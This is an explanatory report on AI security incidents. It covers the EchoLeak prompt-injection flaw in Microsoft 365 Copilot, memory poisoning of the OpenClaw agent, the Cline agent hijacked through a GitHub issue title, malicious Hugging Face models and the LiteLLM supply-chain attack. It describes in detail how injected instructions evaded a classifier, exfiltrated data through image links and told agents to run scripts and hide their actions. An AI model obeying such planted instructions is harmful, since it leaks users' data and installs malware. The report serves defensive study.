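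Suppose an employee of the insurance company jailbreaks the assistant to write a letter that tricks pensioners into giving up their savings. The employee had permission to log in, the assistant stays available, no customer's data leaks and nobody has altered the model. The victims are the pensioners, who may never have heard of the company. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider makes the assistant act against its user.

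Calling the letter a violation of integrity is defensible, because the assistant did something its owner had forbidden, but the label hides a difference in how easily the failure is detected. A company whose malware detector fails will often find an infected computer, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model got what they wanted and has no reason to report it. The person harmed may not know which model was responsible. The provider therefore has to look for misuse itself, which is why it stores and reviews requests even though this reduces customers' privacy.

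The AI Incident Database files the Storm-2139 case under malicious actors and misuse. Microsoft had to describe it differently in court, because a company can generally sue only over harm to its own interests. Its seven claims, none of which belongs to the people in the pictures, concern unauthorised access, copyright, trademarks, racketeering and interference with its property and contracts. The trademark claim is based on Microsoft's name appearing in the pictures' metadata.

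Storm-2139's users were not authorised, so the case combines misuse with ordinary theft. Microsoft alleges that three unnamed defendants used the stolen access, but they do not appear to have made any forbidden pictures, so their alleged offence was only against Microsoft and the customers whose keys they used. A paying customer who got DALL·E to produce an intimate picture of a real person would harm that person just as much as Storm-2139's users harmed the people in their pictures, without stealing anything.

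## Hidden instructions in an email: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In indirect prompt injection, a user who asks for something ordinary is harmed by an outsider's instructions to the AI system. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that one email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send the company's internal data to the attacker, without anyone clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws.

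### From the inbox to the attacker's server

To answer employees' questions about their work, Copilot first searches the company's data for relevant passages and adds them to the language model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, according to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Although only employees can question Copilot, anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may then retrieve that email.

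Microsoft used a classifier to catch emails containing instructions for the model. Aim's researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Office emails often ask people to collect information and pass it on, so the classifier had few signs that the message was an attack.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind often turn each passage into a list of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would come up only for questions on that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many subjects, such as staff leave and training new employees, and repeated the instructions in each section.

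Suppose employees ask about 20 subjects equally often, and Copilot retrieves each section of an email only for questions about one subject, with a different subject for each section. An email with one section has a 5% chance of being retrieved for a given question, and a 40% chance of being retrieved at least once over ten questions. With ten sections, the chances are 50% and 99.9%.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model's input contained both the email's text and the company's documents. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A server records every address requested from it, so a request for that address would deliver the information to the attacker. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise links written in a less common format.

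Unlike a link, an image needs no click, because the browser fetches it as soon as it displays the answer. Microsoft had restricted the browser to images from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. However, one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address a caller supplies, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

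The attack was therefore "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but it still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

### Severity, repair and victims

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both organizations judged that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and could seriously damage confidentiality. Microsoft's rating is higher because it also includes harm beyond the flawed component and a small loss of integrity.

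Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim knew of no setting that could have protected them before the fix.

Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Both statements probably rely on Microsoft's own records, since outsiders can't search its servers for traces of an attack. They are still fairly good evidence that the flaw wasn't exploited, because Microsoft knew which pattern to look for.

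Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a real product, but the only known data thefts were in Aim's own tests. Willison (2025) had already seen the basic method, which hides stolen data in a link, in a dozen products. Aim's advance was making this work without a click from the user. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how new this one was.

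### One channel for instructions and data

The closest older attack is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose the insurance company's website has a box for a claim number, and its software pastes whatever the visitor types into a SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the command and perhaps download every claim in the database.

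Programmers prevent this with a parameterized query. They send the database a fixed command with a blank in it, and send the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the text only as a value to look up.

Language models have no equivalent. A model computes

P(next token | system prompt, question, retrieved documents)

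and everything to the right of the bar reaches it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around an email to label it as data, but the markers are tokens too. The model has merely learned to give marked text less authority, and unusual wording can overcome what it has learned. The database's separation holds whatever the visitor types.

The comparison with SQL also fails because a claim number should never be run as a command, whereas an assistant often has good reason to follow instructions in an email. An employee who asks the assistant to "deal with this customer's request" wants it to act on what the customer wrote, within limits the employee hasn't stated. Even a model that could always identify the source of each sentence would have to determine which requests to carry out.

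In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing prompt injection to a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so companies should reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack rather than wait for a complete fix.

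His argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't rule out building one with separate channels. But it gives companies a good reason not to count on such a model. SQL injection had a complete fix, yet by his account attacks didn't peak until around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described.

The single channel also explains why protections against jailbreaks did so little to stop EchoLeak. Unlike a jailbreak, EchoLeak needed no forbidden content, since a project name inside a web address is harmless text. The harm came from who had written the instruction and where the answer went, which a content filter that looks for violence or weapons does not check.

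### Tools and memory

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The insurance company's assistant has the first two, because it can look up customers and reads incoming mail. If its answers can load images from outside, it also has the third. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, though an attacker might still get the assistant to delete a file or approve a payment.

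OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has far more access than Copilot. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and it became popular within weeks. Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) notes that the assistant can run any command on its owner's computer, stores passwords and keys unencrypted, and keeps a permanent memory.

The American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases. In one, HiddenLayer's researchers hid instructions in a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, it ran a script that added the researchers' instructions to its future system prompts. The researchers could then send OpenClaw new commands from their own server.

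EchoLeak would have stolen data only when Copilot retrieved the email, but instructions saved in an agent's memory can keep working after the attacker has taken down the original page. MITRE found that the agent OpenClaw stored web pages, its owner's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one or when it should expire. Weeks later, the agent could therefore mistake an instruction from a stranger's website for one of its owner's preferences.

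All four of MITRE's cases came from researchers, so we can learn little from them about how often criminals attack OpenClaw. The same is true of the four July 2026 attacks on AI agents, including one that used poisoned memory, in Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*.

### The Cline release

In February 2026, someone did exploit an AI agent vulnerable to prompt injection. The agent belonged to Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant and publishes its code on GitHub, where users report problems by opening an "issue". Cline had set up the agent, based on Claude, in December 2025 to sort these issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it.

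In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains how an attacker could get from there to Cline's customers. Instructions in the title of a GitHub issue could make the agent run the attacker's code. The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the program that built new releases each night. The attacker could fill this storage until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly program would load the altered files and expose the keys Cline used to publish its software.

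The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1. Cline did nothing until he published it on February 9, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public index of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used that key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

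Rizwan says an attacker could have carried out the injection, but not that this attacker did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a newsletter article, traced the attack to a particular issue whose title contained instructions. Based on both accounts, the attacker probably got in through injection.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be smaller, since one developer or automated system can download a package several times. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and posed no security risk. The attacker could have published something much worse, but this assessment seems too relaxed, because people who had not asked for OpenClaw now had an agent with wide access to their computers, and MITRE had just documented several ways to take it over.

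Other reports from 2026 suggest that criminals are trying the method too. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security says it found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file directed coding agents to install malware and steal login tokens. The firm stopped the attack before it did much damage, but could not establish how the file got there.

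### Training and detection

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. In a typical example, the system prompt forbids sharing customers' addresses, an email contains a request for one, and the model gets a reward for obeying the system prompt. Developers can also mark outside text more clearly, and David C notes that Microsoft found this made injection harder. Both methods make the model less likely to follow the wrong instruction, but neither can rule this out.

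*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often commercial models still follow injected instructions, using a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, an assistant was checking a user's mail for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the model followed the instructions and its final answer gave the user no sign that it had done so.

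Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Some attacks worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

These rates are hard to apply to a real company. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages an outsider usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this type. But the averages include many attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker might do better. Sending email costs almost nothing, and at 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Developers have since replaced the models in the test.

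Detection classifiers try to stop hostile text before the model acts on it. Microsoft's failed against EchoLeak, which Ravia blames partly on a shortage of realistic training examples. Detection can also come too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent disguised code to Manus, an AI agent connected to a Gmail account. Manus ran the code while decoding the text and warned the user only afterwards. Its developers have since fixed the flaw.

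Static tests use only known attacks, so they often make these defences look better than they are, as they do with defences against evasion. Suppose a detector catches all 1,000 emails in a collection of known attacks, giving an attack success rate of 0%. An attacker with access to the detector can still try 50 new wordings in private and send only the one that passes.

Defences that do well in static tests can fail when researchers adapt their attacks to them. In 2025 Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tried, and more than half of their attacks succeeded against each one. Late that year Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against injection and jailbreaks. According to DZone, their attacks got past all twelve, most of them more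 than 90% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues note that the attack success rate originally reported for some of these defences was zero.

The 90% is the success rate of attacks that experts had tuned against a particular defence, while the 0.5% is the average across all attempts by hundreds of people. The average might matter more to a company that expects only mass emails, but a company that holds valuable secrets should plan for the experts. Expert-level attacks may also be getting easier to produce. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, had AI coding assistants read the code of three defences and write attacks against them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

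### Designs that limit the damage

A company can also assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the model can do afterwards. David C recommends a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search the company's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so no wording in the email can change it.

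EchoLeak would have failed under this rule, because Copilot could not have combined the outside email with internal documents. But the rule would also have blocked many useful answers, such as when an employee wants to check a supplier's email against the signed contract.

A more flexible design divides the work between two models. David C points to a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on designs against injection. For the insurance company, a two-model version could work like this:

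1. An employee asks the assistant to find the claim number in a customer's email and draft a reply.
2. The first model sees only this request and writes a plan: read the email, extract the number, look up the claim, draft the reply.
3. The second model reads the email and returns the number. It has no tools.
4. Ordinary software carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and refuses to send claim records to anyone but the policyholder.

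Instructions in the email reach only the second model, so they can't add a step to the plan. They can still corrupt the answer to a step, for example by making the second model return someone else's claim number, so the software has to check who may receive the record. The design also works badly when the employee can't say in advance what needs doing, as in the request "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

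MITRE recommends that a person approve each risky action. This works best when the requests are rare and short, such as "send this file to this address?" Reviewing everything an agent has done is much harder, because its logs are long and, as the competition showed, its final answer can look normal. David C also advises companies to log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

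Simple limits on output might have stopped EchoLeak. If Copilot's answers had been unable to load images through a service that contacts outside servers, the stolen data would have stayed in the employee's browser until someone clicked a link. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the less common kinds of links and embedded images from outside content. That closes the route Aim found, but according to Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, Microsoft had already tried to block the attack at several points and failed because "the attack surface is so big" (Fortune, 2025). He expected that a lasting solution would require fundamentally redesigning AI agents.

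## Malware in downloadable models on Hugging Face

An attacker can publish a model and wait for people to download it. The download is usually a folder containing the weights, a description, configuration files and sometimes programs, any of which can be malicious. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Anyone who followed its instructions on a Windows computer installed malware that steals passwords.

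### The fake privacy filter

OpenAI's real Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, finds and removes personal information in text. The fake appeared under the account Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its description was a nearly exact copy of OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. Only the instructions for use were different: users were to download the whole repository and run a script. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the script's stated purpose was to install what the model needed and start it.

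The script first created a dummy model and printed made-up training results. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check. The function instead turned off website certificate checks, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository. The password stealer was never stored on Hugging Face, where a virus scanner might have recognised it. On Linux and macOS the command failed, and the script hid the error.

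On Windows, the command downloaded a second script that asked for administrator rights through the normal Windows prompt, excluded the malware from Microsoft Defender's scans, and launched it with a scheduled task named like Microsoft Edge's updater. The malware collected saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord login data, cryptocurrency wallets, file-server credentials and screenshots. A session cookie keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can often enter the account without a password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it.

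HiddenLayer found the repository on May 7 and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. The repository had collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, numbers that HiddenLayer considers "almost certainly artificially inflated". There is good evidence that the likes were inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by digits, which suggests that a program generated them.

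HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, but 244,000 in 18 hours is almost four a second, which an unknown account is unlikely to reach without automated requests. Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeat HiddenLayer's figures and don't independently confirm them. The number of infected computers is unknown, and even a real download was harmless unless the user then ran the script on Windows.

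HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded under another account on April 24. Their names referred to popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One server in the campaign had distributed a program that contacted a second server, known from an earlier attack with ValleyRAT, a remote access trojan (malware that lets someone control a computer remotely). The Hacker News notes that researchers attribute ValleyRAT only to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns "possibly linked" and thinks they are probably part of a larger operation against open-source software. The shared server is fairly weak evidence for this, since separate criminals can use the same server.

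### Scripts and bought popularity

The fake privacy filter relied on the user to run a program. A model download can also contain a weights file that runs code while loading, or a template or configuration that the loading program executes. Persuading the user to run a program takes the least technical skill, because the attacker only has to make the page look trustworthy.

Popularity helps with that, and attackers can fake it. In late November 2026 the security company JFrog found a campaign that used 201 model repositories and 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages that normally host AI demonstrations. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the pages sent visitors to GitHub and then to a fake download site for cheats in the game Roblox. The site instructed visitors to paste a command into Windows, which installed a password stealer.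 The attackers' accounts had given one another about 340,000 GitHub stars, roughly 200 per repository. The attackers seem to have expected the pages to last only a day or two, and prepared the next batch in the meantime.

Some of the 201 model repositories were empty. The attackers were using Hugging Face's reputation and had no need of a model.

### Weights files that call functions

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Suppose that a program saves the fraction 3/4. The file then contains instructions roughly like these:

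1. Find the function that makes fractions.
2. Take the numbers 3 and 4.
3. Call the function with these numbers and keep the result.

When another program loads the file, Python carries out the instructions and gets 3/4. If someone edits the file so that the first step names Python's print function and the second step supplies the word "hello", loading the file prints "hello" on the screen. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding data, so an attacker can name one that runs operating system commands.

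PyTorch has traditionally saved weights this way because it needs function calls to rebuild its tables of numbers. A malicious file can run the attacker's command and then rebuild the weights correctly, so the user still gets a working model. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default blocked calls to functions outside a short approved list. Users who run older versions or turn this restriction off are still exposed.

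Criminals use this method. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote access trojans when someone loaded them. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) examines two weights files that read sensitive files, collected environment variables (settings where programmers often store access keys) and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it, and a warning on a web page does little to protect automated programs that fetch models by name.

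The best-known case is nullifAI, ReversingLabs' name for a technique it found in two Hugging Face models in February 2025. Both files opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker run commands on it. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check uploads, had flagged neither file.

Picklescan missed the malicious files partly because they used a different compression format from the ZIP archive in which PyTorch normally stores its pickle data. The pickle data was also broken. Python carries out the instructions one at a time, so it ran the attacker's command near the beginning before it reached the damaged part and stopped with an error. heise online's *Hugging Face* explains that security software can fail to interpret such a file even though the command still runs on the victim's computer. Wiz's *Malicious AI Models Bypass Picklescan Detection* adds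 that Picklescan searched for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker could choose one missing from the list.

The two models were probably less dangerous than the publicity suggested. Their unusual compression also kept PyTorch's standard function from loading them automatically, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. They didn't imitate a well-known model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the disclosure, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, and Picklescan can now find threats in broken files. But this fix doesn't remove the more general weakness, which is that a scanner has to interpret a file the same way as the program that loads it. Any difference between the two gives an attacker a way to hide code.

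### Chat templates and the "uncensored" models

Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights and their description in a single file. The file usually also contains a chat template, a small program that assembles the text the model reads. The loading software runs this program before every answer.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five models with hostile templates. Düzgün, who publishes at the security site Malspark, had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. The five models came from two accounts and were all advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

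Loading these models does not infect a computer, because programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted environment that can't reach the operating system. The attackers used the template only to add text to the conversation without displaying it in the chat window. A person or another program then had to run a command for the computer to be infected.

An account called Mir2k attached a Windows trojan to the end of two model files. The template instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it found the model file on the computer, extracted the trojan and started it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the trojan could, among other things, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer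 was idle.

Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless templates on November 22 and 24, then replaced the templates on November 26. Someone who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, although the trojan was already in the file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon. Mir2k presumably planned to fill them later.

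The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This is indirect prompt injection, but the attacker's text arrives in the model file instead of an email. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

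The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by November 27. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the count was 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. As with the Cline release, fewer people may have been affected than there were downloads, and many who downloaded the models probably never ran the command. KIberblick says the number of infected computers is unknown.

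On November 29, KIberblick independently found that a model from timdedid was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, and that its fingerprint was identical to that of the hostile file Düzgün had described. This confirms that the file existed and had spread to a second platform, but Düzgün remains the only source for how the trojan behaves.

Uncensored models make sense as bait. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. The original developers rarely offer such versions, so people who want one usually have to get it from a stranger. They may also think it normal for the model to look a little unofficial.

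Configuration files can cause code to run when a model is loaded. Some models need Python code that the standard software doesn't include, so their configuration names a program in the repository. The user normally has to permit this program to run, but may do so routinely if the model won't start otherwise. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this kind of risk.

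### Why testing the answers doesn't help

None of these attacks changes what the model has learned. Düzgün's tool for cleaning GGUF files removes the trojan without changing any weights, whereas a backdoor from poisoned training data is in the weights and can't be removed without changing them. The loading software reads only the parts of the file listed in the file's header, so it never reads the trojan at the end, and the trojan has no effect on the model's answers.

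Suppose the insurance company's engineers compare a downloaded model with the original developer's version on 1,000 questions about claims. If the weights are genuine and the template adds nothing to those questions, both versions should do equally well. The engineers would learn that the model answers such questions well, but not whether its pickle file had copied their passwords while loading.

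### Counting malicious models

Estimates of how common malicious models are depend heavily on the definition. In early 2024 JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden and unwanted actions when someone loaded them, according to an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg (2024) reposted. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog called only ten "truly malicious", because they compromised the user's security.

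*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model as malicious if it performs any dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a network connection. That definition alone would include some legitimate programs and most demonstrations, so the study looked for models that do this without the user's knowledge and try to affect the user in some way. A researcher's demonstration can still meet both conditions, and someone usually has to read the code to decide whether harm was intended.

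*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes the largest of the early searches. Its detection system, MalHug, ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese technology company Ant Group. MalHug extracts the code from model files and from the scripts that load datasets, traces how data flows through it and looks for suspicious patterns.

| Search | Material | Found | Counted as malicious |
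|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Hugging Face models | about 100 | Hidden, unwanted actions on loading |
| JFrog, 2024 | The same models | 10 | Actions that compromised the user's security |
| *Models Are Codes* | over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 91 models, 9 dataset scripts | Malicious code in model files or loading scripts |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 model repositories | 5 models | Hostile chat templates, in two cases with a hidden program |

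MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,700, and Düzgün found about one in 650,000. This difference does not show that the platform became 80 times safer, because Düzgün looked at chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, and probably would not have counted a hostile pickle file or start-up script. Düzgün also counted only models still online on the day of the scan, which excluded the fake privacy filter that Hugging Face had removed six months earlier.

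Judging by both rates, a model picked at random is very unlikely to contain malware. But people pick models that are trending or have familiar names, which is why the attackers copied OpenAI's description and apparently bought likes.

### Safer formats

A safetensors file stores a model's weights as numbers, with a description of how to arrange them. The format has no way to name a function, so loading the file can't run code the way loading a pickle file can. The loader also rejects any file with extra data after the weights, so Mir2k could not have attached a trojan to the end.

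Safetensors protects only the weights file. Models in this format also have chat templates, which are stored in a separate file, and timdedid's method would work with them. Safetensors would not have helped users of the fake privacy filter either, because they ran a script.

Even a weights-only file can hide data. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that stored malware in the last bits of the weights. Changing the last eight bits of a 32-bit weight alters its value by less than 0.004%, which would hardly affect the model's answers. At one byte per weight, Mir2k's 11.47 MB trojan would fit into about 0.13% of the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model. But hidden data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so the attacker would still need a script, a careless user or an agent.

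*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. About 15% of these would not load under restrictive rules such as PyTorch's, which gives users a reason to switch the rules off. The team built a loader that works out in advance which functions a particular machine learning library needs and refuses all others. It rejected every malicious model in their test set, but it loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. A company that uses a few well-known models could accept that, but a researcher who tries dozens a week would probably go back to ordinary loading.

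### Scanning

A list of approved functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because Python has far more functions than anyone can review, but it still doesn't cover scripts or templates. According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus products nor pickle scanners flagged the five models while they were online. Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to its documentation, which KIberblick cites. The name of Mir2k's more popular upload gives its size as 9 billion parameters, and a model of that size takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

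Mir2k had also prepared for scanners that do open large files. One trojan had half a megabyte of filler after it, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus products recognise.

False alarms limit how strict a platform can be. If a scanner flagged one in every 1,000 harmless repositories, a scan of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories would produce about 3,270 false alarms, compared with the five models Düzgün found. Someone would have to examine every flagged repository, or the platform would block thousands of honest developers.

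Another approach is to load the model and monitor its behavior. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a detector that does this, ModelShield, and reports four previously unknown malware samples on Hugging Face. Compressed and broken files are less of an obstacle to this approach, because the malware eventually has to act. But monitoring a file as it loads would not reveal Mir2k's trojan, which stays inactive until the user runs the command. Malware can also check whether it is being monitored. The program behind the fake privacy filter looked for virtual machines, analysis tools and suspiciously small disks.

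### Signing and isolation

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It could have shown that the fake privacy filter didn't come from OpenAI, if users had checked. It offers little protection against accounts like Mir2k, which could have signed its own malware. KIberblick recommends that companies start from a link on the developer's own website and record the exact version they have tested. Anyone who had stayed on Mir2k's first version would have avoided the hostile template but would still have had the trojan on their disk.

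Isolation protects users even when they trust a malicious file. If the insurance company's engineers load a new model on a machine without internet access or stored passwords, a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker and a password stealer has little to take. The fake privacy filter's script would have failed on such a machine when it tried to fetch its command.

Isolating the machine that runs the model doesn't stop an employee from copying Mir2k's command from the chat window to an ordinary office computer. The command would probably have failed there, because it searched the user's own folders for the model file, which would be on the server. A command that downloaded the trojan from the internet would have worked. For agents, the company can require a person's approval before any command runs. ThreatRoundup also recommends loading each model with a reviewed template, so that the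 software ignores the one in the file.

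## A compromised software library: LiteLLM in March 2026

On March 24, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the index of Python packages. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that imitate familiar names, like the fake privacy filter on Hugging Face. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that these attackers instead put malware into a package people already used.

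### From a security scanner to the package index

The attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security program that checks software for known flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) dates the first break-in at Trivy to late February. Aqua disclosed it on March 1 and replaced its credentials over several days. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the company said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

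On March 19 the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. In the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, they also moved 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious code. A tag is a readable name for one state of a project's code, and anyone with enough access can move it to a different state. Projects that used one of these tags, even for an old version, therefore got the attackers' code. According to its own timeline, Aqua Security (2026) contained the attack in about three hours.

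LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline always installed the newest Trivy without comparing it with a known checksum. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds that every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment. That environment also held the permanent credentials for publishing on PyPI, so the malicious scanner could read them.

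Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their current understanding, and the dates are consistent with it. TeamPCP attacked another security company, Checkmarx, on March 23 and used LiteLLM's credentials on March 24, five days after the malicious version of Trivy came out.

### Why the source code looked clean

LiteLLM's source code is public on GitHub, but most people install the package from PyPI, where the project uploads it separately. Anyone with the right credentials can upload a package that doesn't match the source. TeamPCP did this without needing to change the code on GitHub. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted that GitHub had no release or tag for the new version.

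The malicious code was in the published package but not in the public source on GitHub, so reading all of the source would not have revealed it, and installing LiteLLM from GitHub would have been safe. Comparing the package with the source would have exposed the difference. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier releases with their source, and all of them matched.

### What the malware collected and installed

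The first malicious version, 1.82.7, carried the malware in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server, so the malware would start when a program loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file. Such files mainly list where to look for libraries, but Python also runs certain lines of code in them every time it starts. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

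The malware searched the computer for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services, databases, remote logins and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found so that only the attackers could read it, and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. It also tried to install a backdoor that would remain after the victim removed LiteLLM. On Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, it read all the stored secrets it could reach and tried to install the backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

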